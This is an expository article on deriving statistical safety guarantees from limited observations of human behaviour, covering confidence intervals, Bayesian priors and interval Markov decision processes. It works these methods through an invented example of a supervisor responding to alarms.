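# Safety Guarantees from Limited Data on Human Behaviour

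## How observed behaviour becomes a safety claim

Many automated systems are safe only if people do their part. A driver-assistance system depends on a driver who takes over when it reaches its limits, and the alarms in a power station depend on somebody who answers them. To show that such a system is safe, engineers need probabilities for what people will do. They have to estimate these from a finite number of observations, which always leaves some doubt. A safety guarantee from limited data states that doubt explicitly, as in "with 99% confidence, the probability of harm is at most 5%". The methods for deriving such guarantees come from statistics and from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of a system from a mathematical model of it.

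*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the prevalent approach as a loop. The analyst samples observations, infers a range for each probability, solves the model for the range of possible outcomes, and collects more data if that range is too wide. With human behaviour, the analyst makes some of the most important decisions before the loop begins, when choosing what to record.

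An invented example shows the steps. An automated system raises an alarm whenever it meets something it cannot handle, and a human supervisor has to respond. Over some weeks the system raises 200 alarms, with these results:

| Supervisor | Alarms | Missed | Observed miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Attentive | 160 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 200 | 6 | 3% |

### From records to a failure probability

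A state describes everything about the situation that the model uses to predict what happens next. Five states are enough here: alarm raised, supervisor attentive, supervisor distracted, alarm handled, and alarm missed. The analyst labels "alarm missed" as unsafe, meaning the system must avoid it.

Choosing the states is a matter of judgement. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) derives coarse models of a driver from a cognitive simulation, for use in human-centred cyber-physical systems (HCPS), where a person and a machine share control. It chooses what to track based on whether the automation can observe it and how well it indicates the driver's mental state. Gaze direction, for example, can stand in for attention. In the supervisor example, the split by attention is useful because conditions change. Suppose that on night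 shifts the supervisor is distracted at half of the alarms. The new miss rate can't be worked out from the total of 6 misses in 200 alone. With the split, it is half of 15%, or 7.5%, if the miss rates within each state stay the same.

Next the analyst counts transitions, the moves from one state to another, which requires a rule defining failure. In their study of nuclear control-room tasks, *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) counted an error even if the operator later corrected it. A team that counted only uncorrected errors could get a lower rate from the same recordings.

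Dividing the counts then gives probabilities of 40/200 for distraction, 6/40 for a miss when distracted, and 0/160 for a miss when attentive. This treats the 40 distracted alarms as repetitions of one experiment. The Markov property, the assumption that the next move depends only on the present state, justifies this. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use the property to cut long recordings into independent trials. The Markov assumption is a strong one for people, since a supervisor who has just answered ten false alarms may treat the eleventh differently.

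A model that gives each state one distribution over next states is a Markov chain. Its failure probability is the probability that a run of the system ever reaches an unsafe state. For a single alarm, two paths lead to a miss, and the calculation adds them:

0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.03

The plain estimate is therefore a 3% chance of a miss per alarm. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a shift with ten alarms is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

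Nobody can list the paths by hand in models with loops and thousands of states, so software commonly uses value iteration. The program gives every unsafe state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly replaces each safe state's value with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. After *i* rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *i* steps, and with more rounds it rises towards the failure probability.

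Usually the system also has choices, such as whether to slow the machine down as well as sound the alarm. A Markov decision process (MDP) models these choices. It has states, available actions and the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A policy specifies which action the system takes in each state. Fixing a policy removes the choice and leaves a Markov chain, whose failure probability the analyst computes as before.

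In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues used human walking data to derive policies for a robot. Their pedestrian model drew on experiments in a virtual environment, and its states recorded the person's position, the direction they faced and which objects were still on the path. A crash meant that the robot and the person occupied the same grid cell. On an 8×8 grid, one policy gave the robot a 99% chance of reaching the far side without a crash within 30 steps, and a 90% chance within 10. Another policy, tuned for speed, gave 93% within 30 steps and 92% within 10. These figures follow from the model's probabilities but carry no confidence level, so they don't show how much walking data the model was based on or how much the results would change if the data were slightly different.

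### Chance and ignorance

The supervisor model has two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the behaviour itself. Even someone who knew that a distracted supervisor misses 15% of alarms could not say whether the next one will be missed. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probability, which remains here because the 15% figure is an estimate from 40 alarms. More observations reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins. A player who knows the bias of each coin can pick the best one and still lose the toss, while a player who does not know the biases also cannot be sure which coin to pick.

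The 3% estimate describes only the chance of a miss, not how much evidence supports it. It would be the same after 3 misses in 100 alarms as after 300 in 10,000, though the larger sample is much stronger evidence. With six misses in 200 alarms, considerable uncertainty remains. If the true miss rate were 5%, 200 independent alarms would still produce six or fewer misses about one time in eight.

The attentive supervisor's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A supervisor who misses 1% of alarms when attentive has about a one in five chance of catching 160 in a row. With that miss rate, the failure probability would be 3.8% per alarm, if the other two estimates were right. Real records have the same pattern. Park and colleagues had 20 professional operators make 714 alarm checks on a simplified reactor simulator, with no errors. The larger data set they used for comparison,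 from full-scale simulators, had one error in 1,387 checks. It would therefore have been wrong to infer an error probability of zero from the clean record and apply it to the full-scale control room.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, a confidence interval cannot prove that a transition is absent, no matter how many observations have failed to show it. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. It is hard to see what would justify such a minimum for a rare human lapse.

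A small sample can leave a probability very uncertain. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die thrown five times without a particular face coming up. A standard method then puts the probability of that face between 0 and 0.55, at a confidence level of 90%. Even if a million throws all showed the same face, this would not strictly rule out a fair die, though a fair die would be extremely unlikely to produce that result.

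Errors of this sort do more damage once an analyst uses the model to choose a policy because, as Suilen and colleagues note, optimal policies are highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. If the model puts the probability of an attentive miss at zero, it will show no benefit from slowing the machine down while the supervisor is paying attention. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an alternative to the natural step of plugging the observed averages into the model, which is to keep every set of transition probabilities that is plausible given the data. Together these form the uncertainty set, and the analyst looks for a policy that performs well whichever member of it is true. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) shows how to make the uncertainty set smaller when several transitions depend on the same unknown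 quantities.

### The bound on harm and the confidence in the bound

A guarantee built this way contains two numbers. The bound is the highest failure probability the guarantee allows. The confidence level, 1 − δ, applies to the method that produced the bound, where δ is the method's allowed chance of error.

Researchers can be highly confident that a risk is high. Suppose they watched the supervisor through 100,000 distracted alarms and counted 15,000 misses. If the alarms were independent, the researchers could be more than 99% confident that the miss rate lies between 14% and 16%, but the supervisor would still miss about one distracted alarm in seven. A reassuring bound can also have hardly any support. After five alarms and no misses, somebody might claim that the miss rate is below 1%. But a supervisor who misses exactly 1% of alarms would answer five in a row 95% of the time, so the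 record supports the claim with only about 5% confidence.

A 95% confidence level means that if many teams each collected their own 200 alarms and applied the same method, at least about 95% of the resulting bounds would be true. Any one bound is either true or false. The 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* notes. This condition matters a great deal for human data. Even trained people misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey in which Hoekstra and colleagues showed 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Critics have disputed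 the questionnaire's design, but later surveys with the same statements found similar difficulties.

How a team collects data can also invalidate the stated confidence. If a team keeps watching the supervisor, recalculates the bound after every shift and stops as soon as the bound looks good enough, it has many chances to get a favourable result by luck. Kueffner and colleagues found this flaw in most earlier work that repeats the sample-infer-solve loop, and they show that it invalidates the proofs of correctness. The stated confidence has to account for every look at the data, including those after which the team continued collecting.

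A decision-maker may want a single figure that combines the bound with the doubt about it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive one for the worst case. They treat confidence as an expert's degree of belief, which is a different thing from the long-run success rate of a method. Suppose the expert believes with probability 1 − x that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case it sits right at y if the expert is correct, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

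(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most one in a thousand, the overall probability of failure could be as high as about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the bound. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the bound is wrong. To support an overall figure of one in a thousand, the expert could claim a bound of one in ten thousand, but would need 99.91% confidence in it.

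The formula is deliberately harsh because it assumes that a system that breaks its bound fails every time, which is seldom true. The underlying problem remains without that assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 specialists to judge a safety function. Three were very doubtful, and the other nine were about 90% confident that its failure probability per demand was below 1%. Yet when the researchers averaged over everything those nine thought possible, the failure probability was 1%, right on the limit. According to the researchers, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 required only 70% confidence for operating history.

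### Why human data are scarce

More observations would reduce the ignorance, but observing people is expensive and takes time, often that of several specialists. According to Park and colleagues, a full-scale control-room study requires a simulator, paid operators, experts to write the scenarios and catalogue the results, and a utility willing to release the data. Many widely used methods for estimating human error in nuclear plants still rely on a data set from the early 1960s to the early 1980s, most of it from outside the nuclear industry and some of it expert judgement. Newer collections grow slowly. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports that a Korean project gathered 165 training records from digital control rooms in three years.

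Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than licensed operators, but their error rates can change with practice. In *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023), the error rate of 16 students fell from 2.4% to 0.7% over four sessions on a simplified simulator, close to the 0.6% of professional operators in an earlier experiment. An analyst who used only the first session would have estimated an error rate more than three times that of the last.

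Dangerous situations are the hardest to observe, because researchers cannot stage them freely. Junges and colleagues point out that repeated physical experiments with robots may put people at risk. Waiting for dangerous situations to arise naturally is slow, and *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that a safer vehicle meets fewer of them and so yields less data on how to handle them. In the supervisor example, the supervisor is distracted during only one alarm in five. Raising the number of alarms observed with a distracted supervisor from 40 to 400 would mean waiting for about 2,000 alarms in all, or distracting the supervisor on purpose while the machine is running.

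## Confidence intervals for a single behavioural probability

Estimating any one of the three probabilities in the supervisor model is like estimating the bias of a coin. The analyst observes n independent trials, counts k events, and estimates the unknown probability p as k/n. The analyst then calculates a range around k/n that covers p at the chosen confidence level.

### Hoeffding's inequality

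According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, the leading algorithms for checking models with unknown probabilities use Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. The inequality limits the chance that an observed rate differs from the true probability p by t or more, whatever p is.

The proof is short. Write Xᵢ = 1 if the supervisor misses alarm i and Xᵢ = 0 otherwise, and pick any positive number λ. The observed rate exceeds p by at least t exactly when exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is at least exp(λnt). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level, so

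P(k/n − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) × mean of exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − p))

Because the trials are independent, the mean on the right is a product of n separate means. Hoeffding showed that each of them is at most exp(λ²/8) for any variable between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most exp(−λnt + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Errors in the other direction have the same limit, so the total chance of an error of t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width of the interval:

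t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence, the half-width is 21.5 percentage points for the 40 distracted alarms and 10.7 points for the 160 attentive ones. The confidence interval for the miss rate is therefore 0 to 36.5% for distracted alarms and 0 to 10.7% for attentive ones.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as much data. A half-width of one percentage point needs about 18,400 observations at 95% confidence and about 38,000 at 99.9%. Raising the confidence takes much less extra data than narrowing the interval. This helps in a full model, where the analyst has to split δ over many probabilities and so needs higher confidence for each one.

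### The exact interval

Hoeffding's half-width does not depend on the observed rate. It has to be wide enough for the worst case, p = 0.5, where observed rates vary most. The variance of one trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01. For a lapse this rare, the formula therefore allows for about 25 times the actual variance.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, avoids this by working with the exact binomial probabilities. To find the upper end, the analyst raises p until a count as low as the one observed would have a probability of only δ/2. The upper end U is the solution of

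Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. For the lower end, the analyst lowers p until a count as high as the one observed has a probability of δ/2. For six misses in 40 alarms this gives 5.7% to 29.8%, which is not only narrower than Hoeffding's range but also rules out a miss rate near zero.

How much Clopper–Pearson improves on Hoeffding's method depends on the observed rate. When Meggendorfer and colleagues assumed the least favourable case, with events in half of the trials, Hoeffding's method needed 1.2 to 1.44 times as many samples as Clopper–Pearson across their benchmark models. They also found that the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction does slightly better than Clopper–Pearson near one half, but that Clopper–Pearson is narrower near 0 and 1. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the better of these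 two for most safety-relevant lapses, which have rates near 0.

### No misses in 160 alarms

The attentive supervisor's record is the extreme case. If the miss rate is p, the chance of n alarms without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a safety claim only the upper limit matters, so the analyst can spend all of δ on that side, as long as they decide this before seeing the data. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record has probability δ:

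p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

With no misses in 160 alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/160), or about 1.9%. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the bound is close to 3/n for large n, where n is the number of alarms. A single miss in the 160 alarms would have raised the bound to 2.9%. The 3/n rule applies to any record with no failures, including a test in which a language model produces no harmful output.

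Hoeffding's one-sided bound for the same record is 9.7%, and it would take about 4,350 alarms without a miss to bring it down to 1.9%. The gap grows as the target gets stricter. To show that a miss rate is below 0.1%, the exact method needs about 3,000 alarms without a miss, while Hoeffding's needs about 1.5 million. An analyst who uses Hoeffding's bound could easily conclude that a feasible study is impossible.

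### What coverage means

A method's long-run success rate is called its coverage. Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson intervals have coverage of at least 1 − δ for every p. Many textbook intervals lack this guarantee. For instance, the Wilson interval without continuity correction reaches the stated level only on average over all values of p.

Clopper–Pearson coverage is often higher than stated because counts are whole numbers. With 160 alarms, the lowest possible one-sided upper bound is about 1.9%, so the bound is never wrong if the supervisor's true miss rate is 1%. If the true rate is 2%, the bound is wrong only when the supervisor misses no alarms, which happens in about 4% of studies.

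That last case also shows that 95% coverage applies to the whole set of studies, not separately to those with no misses. Suppose 1,000 teams each study a supervisor who misses 2% of alarms. About 39 of them see no misses and report an upper bound of 1.9%, which is too low. The other teams see at least one miss and report true bounds, so the method still achieves its 95% coverage. If only the teams that saw no misses publish, readers may see only false bounds.

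Besides a sample size fixed in advance, coverage assumes a miss rate that stays the same throughout.

### More than two outcomes

People often have more than two options. A supervisor might handle the alarm, ignore it, call a colleague or shut the machine down. One way to treat the whole distribution at once is the L1 ball. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, and the ball contains every distribution within a set distance of the observed one. With m outcomes, the radius is

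√( 2 ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ) / n )

The term 2ᵐ − 2 counts the groups that contain some but not all of the outcomes. The formula follows from applying Hoeffding's one-sided inequality to each group with an equal share of δ. By the union bound, the chance of any error is at most the sum of these shares, which is δ. Half the radius is the most probability that can have moved from some outcomes to others.

With 1,000 observations spread evenly over ten outcomes, the ball allows a total of 7.0 percentage points to have moved at 95% confidence, possibly all to one outcome. Ten separate Hoeffding intervals, each with a tenth of δ, allow any single outcome to rise by only 5.5 points. But they also allow five outcomes to rise by 5.5 points each while the others fall, a total shift of 27 points. The ball is therefore better when harm depends on many small shifts at once. If harm depends on one rare response,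 the separate intervals are tighter whenever there are four or more outcomes, and exact intervals are tighter still.

The ball requires more samples as the number of outcomes grows, because ln(2ᵐ) grows in proportion to m. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for algorithms that improve a policy using a fixed set of past data. Any state might lead to any other, so the number of samples that the standard guarantee requires for each state and action grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. They replace one choice among many outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no steps. In the supervisor's case, the first step would be whether they handled the alarm, the next whether they ignored it given that they did not handle it, and so on. Each step has only two outcomes, so the ball and Hoeffding's interval coincide. The number of samples required then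 grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

All of this assumes that the analyst can list the outcomes beforehand. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer consider distributions with a potentially unlimited number of outcomes and conclude that no error bound can then hold for every distribution. The best available bounds depend on the data. This matters for human behaviour because people can always do something the analyst did not anticipate.

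### Credible intervals and the role of the prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing their beliefs about p before the study. They then use Bayes' theorem to give more weight to values of p under which the observed data are more probable. The result is the posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval is a range of values of p that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

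The usual prior for a single probability p is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After k misses in n alarms, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k, so a and b act like counts of alarms missed and handled before the study began. With a = b = 1, all values of p are equally likely at the start. After 160 alarms with no misses, 95% of the posterior then lies below 1.84%, almost the same as the exact confidence bound of 1.85%.

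An informative prior gives a very different result. If the analyst believes that the miss rate is around 0.5% and chooses a = 1 and b = 199, the prior puts 95% of the probability on miss rates below 1.5% before the supervisor has answered any alarms. Twenty alarms without a miss lower this limit only to 1.4%, so nearly all of the precision comes from the prior.

With a credible bound, the analyst gives up the guarantee that holds for every p. If this supervisor misses 5% of alarms, a study of 20 alarms would need at least six misses to push the bound above 5%, so the bound would be false in more than 999 of 1,000 repetitions. The 95% is correct only on average over miss rates drawn from the prior. It is easy to choose a mistaken prior about people's behaviour. A confident prior based on professional operators, for example, would have been badly wrong about Yang and colleagues' students in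 their first session.

Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals for this reason. They see no way to justify a prior for Markov models in general, but they accept credible intervals where the prior is known. Sometimes the prior is nearly known. For example, a company might have long records for 500 supervisors and know how their miss rates vary. When it hires a new supervisor from the same pool, it can use the spread among the 500 as a prior that anybody can check. The 95% then refers to actual people, because about 95% of new supervisors who start with 20 clean alarms have a miss rate inside the interval. A confidence interval does not have this property, as the 39 clean records showed. Ignoring the 500 records would also waste data that were expensive to collect.

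### Intervals for behaviour that changes

More data make a confidence interval narrower, but they also make it harder to notice that a person has changed. Suilen and colleagues developed their linearly updating intervals partly for this problem. The analyst begins with a prior interval for each probability and a strength, which is the number of imaginary observations behind it. After n new observations with k events, each end of the interval moves to

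(strength × old limit + k) / (strength + n)

The strength is also a range, such as 5 to 10. The method uses the higher strength when the observed rates fall within their prior intervals, and the lower one when a rate falls outside its interval, so that the prior belief counts for less.

Suppose the interval for distracted misses is 10% to 20%, with a strength of 50 to 100, and the supervisor then misses 40 of the next 100 alarms. The new interval is 30% to 33%, which is entirely above the old one but has not yet reached the new rate of 40%.

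Strength grows with every observation, so the interval eventually responds slowly to new data. After 10,000 alarms, another 100 would have a weight of only about 1%. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength for changing environments. With a cap of 100, the next 100 alarms would have a weight of 50%.

They tested this on a chain of 30 states by swapping the transition probabilities after 100 to 100,000 runs. Only the linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps made them adapt faster. The researchers left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because a guarantee about a fixed distribution has no meaning once the distribution changes. In stable environments, the linearly updating intervals were also the first to yield an optimal policy in all the benchmarks.

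However, these results are about choosing good policies, and the intervals have no stated coverage. Their width shrinks as 1/n, while the error of an observed rate shrinks only as 1/√n. With a true miss rate of 15% and 10,000 observations, a single update from the default prior gives an interval 0.1 percentage points wide. The observed rate is typically off by about 0.36 points, so the interval would contain the true rate only about one time in nine. The intervals therefore cannot support a PAC guarantee, which is a guarantee that an estimate is within a stated distance of the truth with a stated probability.

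### Priors for events nobody has seen

*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for events that recur and a different one for events that may never have happened. Its example is a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains at an offshore wind farm and cleans them where necessary. Cleaning attempts often fail, so the robot can learn the failure rate as it works. It cannot learn the rate of catastrophic damage in the same way, because a single occurrence probably ends the mission.

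Before each attempt, the robot recalculates its intervals and looks for a plan that keeps the probability of catastrophic failure at or below 5% and leaves enough energy to finish. At the third chain, eight plans were acceptable at first, seven after one failed attempt, and five after two. The third attempt succeeded.

With no observed events, an ordinary posterior is highly sensitive to the choice of prior. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the expert for only a few statements, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 1%". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, so the method finds the lowest and highest posterior means they could give and uses these as the interval.

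In the supervisor example, before any data, the worst prior that fits the expert's statement puts 90% of the belief at a miss rate of 1% and 10% at a miss rate of 100%. Its mean is 10.9%, the same figure that Bloomfield and colleagues' worst-case formula gives. After 20 clean alarms, the highest possible mean falls to 1.2%, because a supervisor who misses everything could not have produced that record. A longer clean record cannot bring it below 1%, because a prior that fits the statement may put the full 90% at exactly that rate.

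Zhao and colleagues consider their framework better than confidence intervals because it uses prior knowledge, and they argue that existing estimators fail when an event has not been observed. The exact zero-event bound still works in that case, though it stays high after a short record. The robot's interval limits only the average of the expert's updated beliefs, so a miss rate well above 1.2% remains possible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even partial priors can be hard to obtain.

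### A behaviour seen zero times in 20 trials

The table applies each method to the same record, 20 alarms with no misses, at a level of 95% where the method has one.

| Method | Upper limit on the miss rate | Coverage guaranteed for every p? |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided | 13.9% | Yes |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 27.4% | Yes |
| L1 ball, two outcomes | 30.4% | Yes |
| L1 ball, five outcomes | 40.0% | Yes |
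| Linearly updating interval, default prior | 20.0% | No |
| Credible interval, all rates equally likely | 13.3% | No |
| Credible interval, prior mean of 0.5% | 1.4% | No |
| Partial prior, 90% sure of less than 1% | 1.2%, for the mean only | No |

The linearly updating figure depends on whether the supervisor's perfect record conflicts with the prior. The default prior of Suilen and colleagues runs from 0.01% to 99.99%, with a strength of 5 to 10. The supervisor handled 100% of the alarms, which is just outside that range, so the record counts as a conflict and the lower strength applies. If it counted as agreement, the limit would be 33.3%.

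Someone who misses one alarm in ten has a 12% chance of getting through 20 alarms without a miss, so every limit that relies mainly on the 20 alarms allows for that miss rate. The 1.4% and 1.2% limits exclude it because the analyst had almost ruled it out before the study began. In the credible interval, the prior is equivalent to 199 additional alarms without a miss, since the Clopper–Pearson bound would need 219 such alarms to reach the same 1.4%.

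## Interval Markov decision processes

The supervisor model has three unknown probabilities, and the failure probability depends on all of them. An interval MDP has a lower and an upper bound for each transition in place of a single probability. For every state s, action a and next state s′,

ℓ(s, a, s′) ≤ P(s, a, s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′)

and the probabilities of all next states must add up to 1. Any choice of probabilities that meets these conditions gives an ordinary MDP, so an interval MDP stands for a whole family of models. A policy's robust value is the highest failure probability it has in any of them. The analyst looks for the policy with the lowest robust value and reports that value as the bound on harm.

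### Why the bound holds

The argument for the bound is short:

1. The analyst gives each of the k unknown probabilities an interval that misses the true value with a probability of at most δ/k.
2. By the union bound, the chance that any of the k intervals misses is at most k × δ/k = δ.
3. With confidence 1 − δ, all the intervals are therefore correct together, and the true model belongs to the family.
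4. The highest failure probability in the family is at least as high as that of any member, including the true model.

Step 1 requires everything that a single interval requires, plus one further condition in a full model, because the number of times a run visits a state can depend on what happened earlier. For example, if a missed alarm makes the supervisor more attentive, the number of alarms that occur while the supervisor is distracted depends on the outcomes the analyst wants to average. Baheri and Wei (2026) address this problem for logs of software agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They fix a number of observations for each state and action before looking at the data, use exactly that many and discard the rest. If the logs contain too few for a state and action, they allow every distribution over the possible outcomes.

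The union bound doesn't require the intervals to be independent, and it is only slightly conservative. If three independent intervals each have an error probability of 0.05/3, all three are correct with probability 95.08%, while the union bound guarantees at least 95%. The analyst can also divide δ unequally among the intervals, provided the shares are fixed in advance.

Schnitzer and colleagues describe the standard choice of k, which is one interval for every combination of state, action and next state. Fewer are often enough. For example, the supervisor model has six uncertain transitions but only three unknowns, because the two probabilities in each state add up to 1. The intervals widen slowly as k increases, since Hoeffding's half-width grows with k only as the square root of ln(2k/δ). Going from three unknown probabilities to three million roughly doubles the width if each still has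 the same number of observations, though collecting that many observations is the harder part.

Step 3 assumes that the Markov property holds and that the list of possible next states is complete. Baheri and Wei point out that adding a next state that never occurs only loosens the bound, while omitting one that does occur invalidates the guarantee. An analyst who is unsure whether a supervisor might switch the alarm off should therefore include that response.

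If the true model is in the family, the robust value is a correct bound for every policy at once. The analyst can therefore search thousands of policies using the same data and pick the best one without a further correction. A team that tested each policy separately and reported the best result would need to correct for the number of policies tested.

### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration computes the worst case over the family. The program starts from the same values as ordinary value iteration, and in each round it updates every safe state:

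Vᵢ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed P of Σ P(s, a, s′) Vᵢ(s′) ]

The maximum is taken over the allowed probabilities, with an imagined adversary, often called nature, picking those that lead to the most harm. Using an adversary to find the worst case does not assume anything about what the supervisor wants. The minimum is taken over the system's actions.

The inner step looks hard because infinitely many distributions fit the intervals, but sorting solves it. The 2024 survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, sets out the procedure for rewards. For harm, it runs as follows:

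1. Sort the next states from the highest failure probability to the lowest.
2. Give each next state its lower bound.
3. Raise the worst next state towards its upper bound, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that ignoring an alarm always causes harm, calling a colleague leads to harm 30% of the time, and handling the alarm never does. The data allow 1% to 15% for ignoring, 5% to 20% for calling and 70% to 90% for handling. The lower bounds add up to 76%, which leaves 24 percentage points to distribute. The adversary uses 14 of them to raise ignoring to 15% and the other 10 to raise calling to 15%. The worst case is then

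0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.195

Taking the upper bounds for both ignoring and calling would give 21%, but the probabilities would then add up to at least 105%. The inner step is similar for an L1 ball, where the adversary moves probability mass of up to half the radius from the safest next states to the most dangerous one.

The program must also run for enough rounds, because values that start at 0 approach the failure probability from below and stopping early underestimates it. If a run lasts at most T steps, T rounds give the exact answer. For runs without a limit, a program can also compute values from above and stop when the upper and lower values meet. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example where this fails. When they compute the guaranteed probability of success, the upper value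 stays at 1 while the lower value settles at 0.1. They therefore multiply the upper value by a factor just below 1 in every round, which forces the two to meet. The result never overstates the probability of success.

Their other algorithm alternates between finding the worst transition probabilities and finding the best policy against them. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five iterations, though each iteration took longer. Both algorithms handled drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions. The model checkers PRISM and Storm include robust value iteration, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026).

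The width of the intervals can change which policy is best. In PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone*, a drone crosses a grid of 5 × 6 cells while wind pushes it off course. It can take a direct route close to some obstacles or a detour through an area where the wind's effect is less certain. The detour is better when the uncertainty is small, but beyond a certain level of uncertainty the direct route is better in the worst case. A robust policy for a system with a human supervisor would similarly tend to avoid situations in which researchers had seldom observed the supervisor.

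### The supervisor's worst case

With δ = 0.05 and k = 3, each interval in the supervisor example can have at most a 0.05/3, or about 1.67%, chance of missing the true value. The table compares two-sided Hoeffding intervals with one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds.

| Quantity | Observed | Upper limit, Hoeffding | Upper limit, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor distracted | 20% | 30.9% | 26.8% |
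| Miss when distracted | 15% | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| Miss when attentive | 0% | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| **Failure probability per alarm** | **3%** | **20.7%** | **10.2%** |
| At least one miss in ten alarms | 26% | 90% | 66% |

Robust value iteration needs two rounds here. In the first, the adversary raises both miss rates to their upper limits. In the second, distraction has become the more dangerous state, so the adversary raises its probability as well. With the Clopper–Pearson bounds, the result is

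0.268 × 0.311 + 0.732 × 0.025 = 0.102

The 3% estimate becomes a guarantee of at most 10.2%, with 95% confidence. Most of the improvement over Hoeffding comes from the exact calculation, because one-sided Hoeffding bounds would still give 19.2%.

About 8.3 of the 10.2 percentage points come from the distracted supervisor, whose miss rate is estimated from only 40 alarms. If ten times as many alarms gave the same proportions, the bound would fall to 4.4%.

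An analyst could also ignore attention and apply a single Clopper–Pearson bound to the 6 misses in 200 alarms. This gives 5.8%, much tighter than the interval model's 10.2%, because it needs only one interval and uses all 200 alarms. But the pooled bound applies only while the supervisor is distracted as often as during the study. It doesn't cover night shifts, with distraction at half of the alarms, whereas the interval model still gives a limit of 16.8%. The interval model's bound is looser, but the model can also answer questions about conditions and policies that the study did not include.

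### How errors add up over a run

The last row of the table shows how uncertainty grows over time. With the Hoeffding intervals, the bound for ten alarms is 90%, which is close to useless. The adversary uses the worst rates at every alarm, so the errors all go in the same direction and add up.

A general limit follows from the L1 distance. Suppose that two models have the same states but that their distributions over next states can differ by up to η. In any one step, at most η/2 of the probability then moves from safer to more dangerous states. Failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this changes the result by at most η/2. Over T steps the two failure probabilities differ by at most

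T × η/2

With η = 0.02, one percentage point of probability can move in each step. The bound may rise by up to 10 percentage points over ten steps and by up to 100 over 100 steps, which is no guarantee. The width of an interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so keeping the same total error over a run ten times as long can require about a hundred times as much data for each transition.

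Baheri and Wei use the same formula to account for violations of the Markov property. If the supervisor's history can shift the distribution of the next response by up to η, the analyst widens each set by η, which adds at most Tη/2 to the bound. The analyst can then keep a simple model of a person whose behaviour depends somewhat on the past, but only for short runs.

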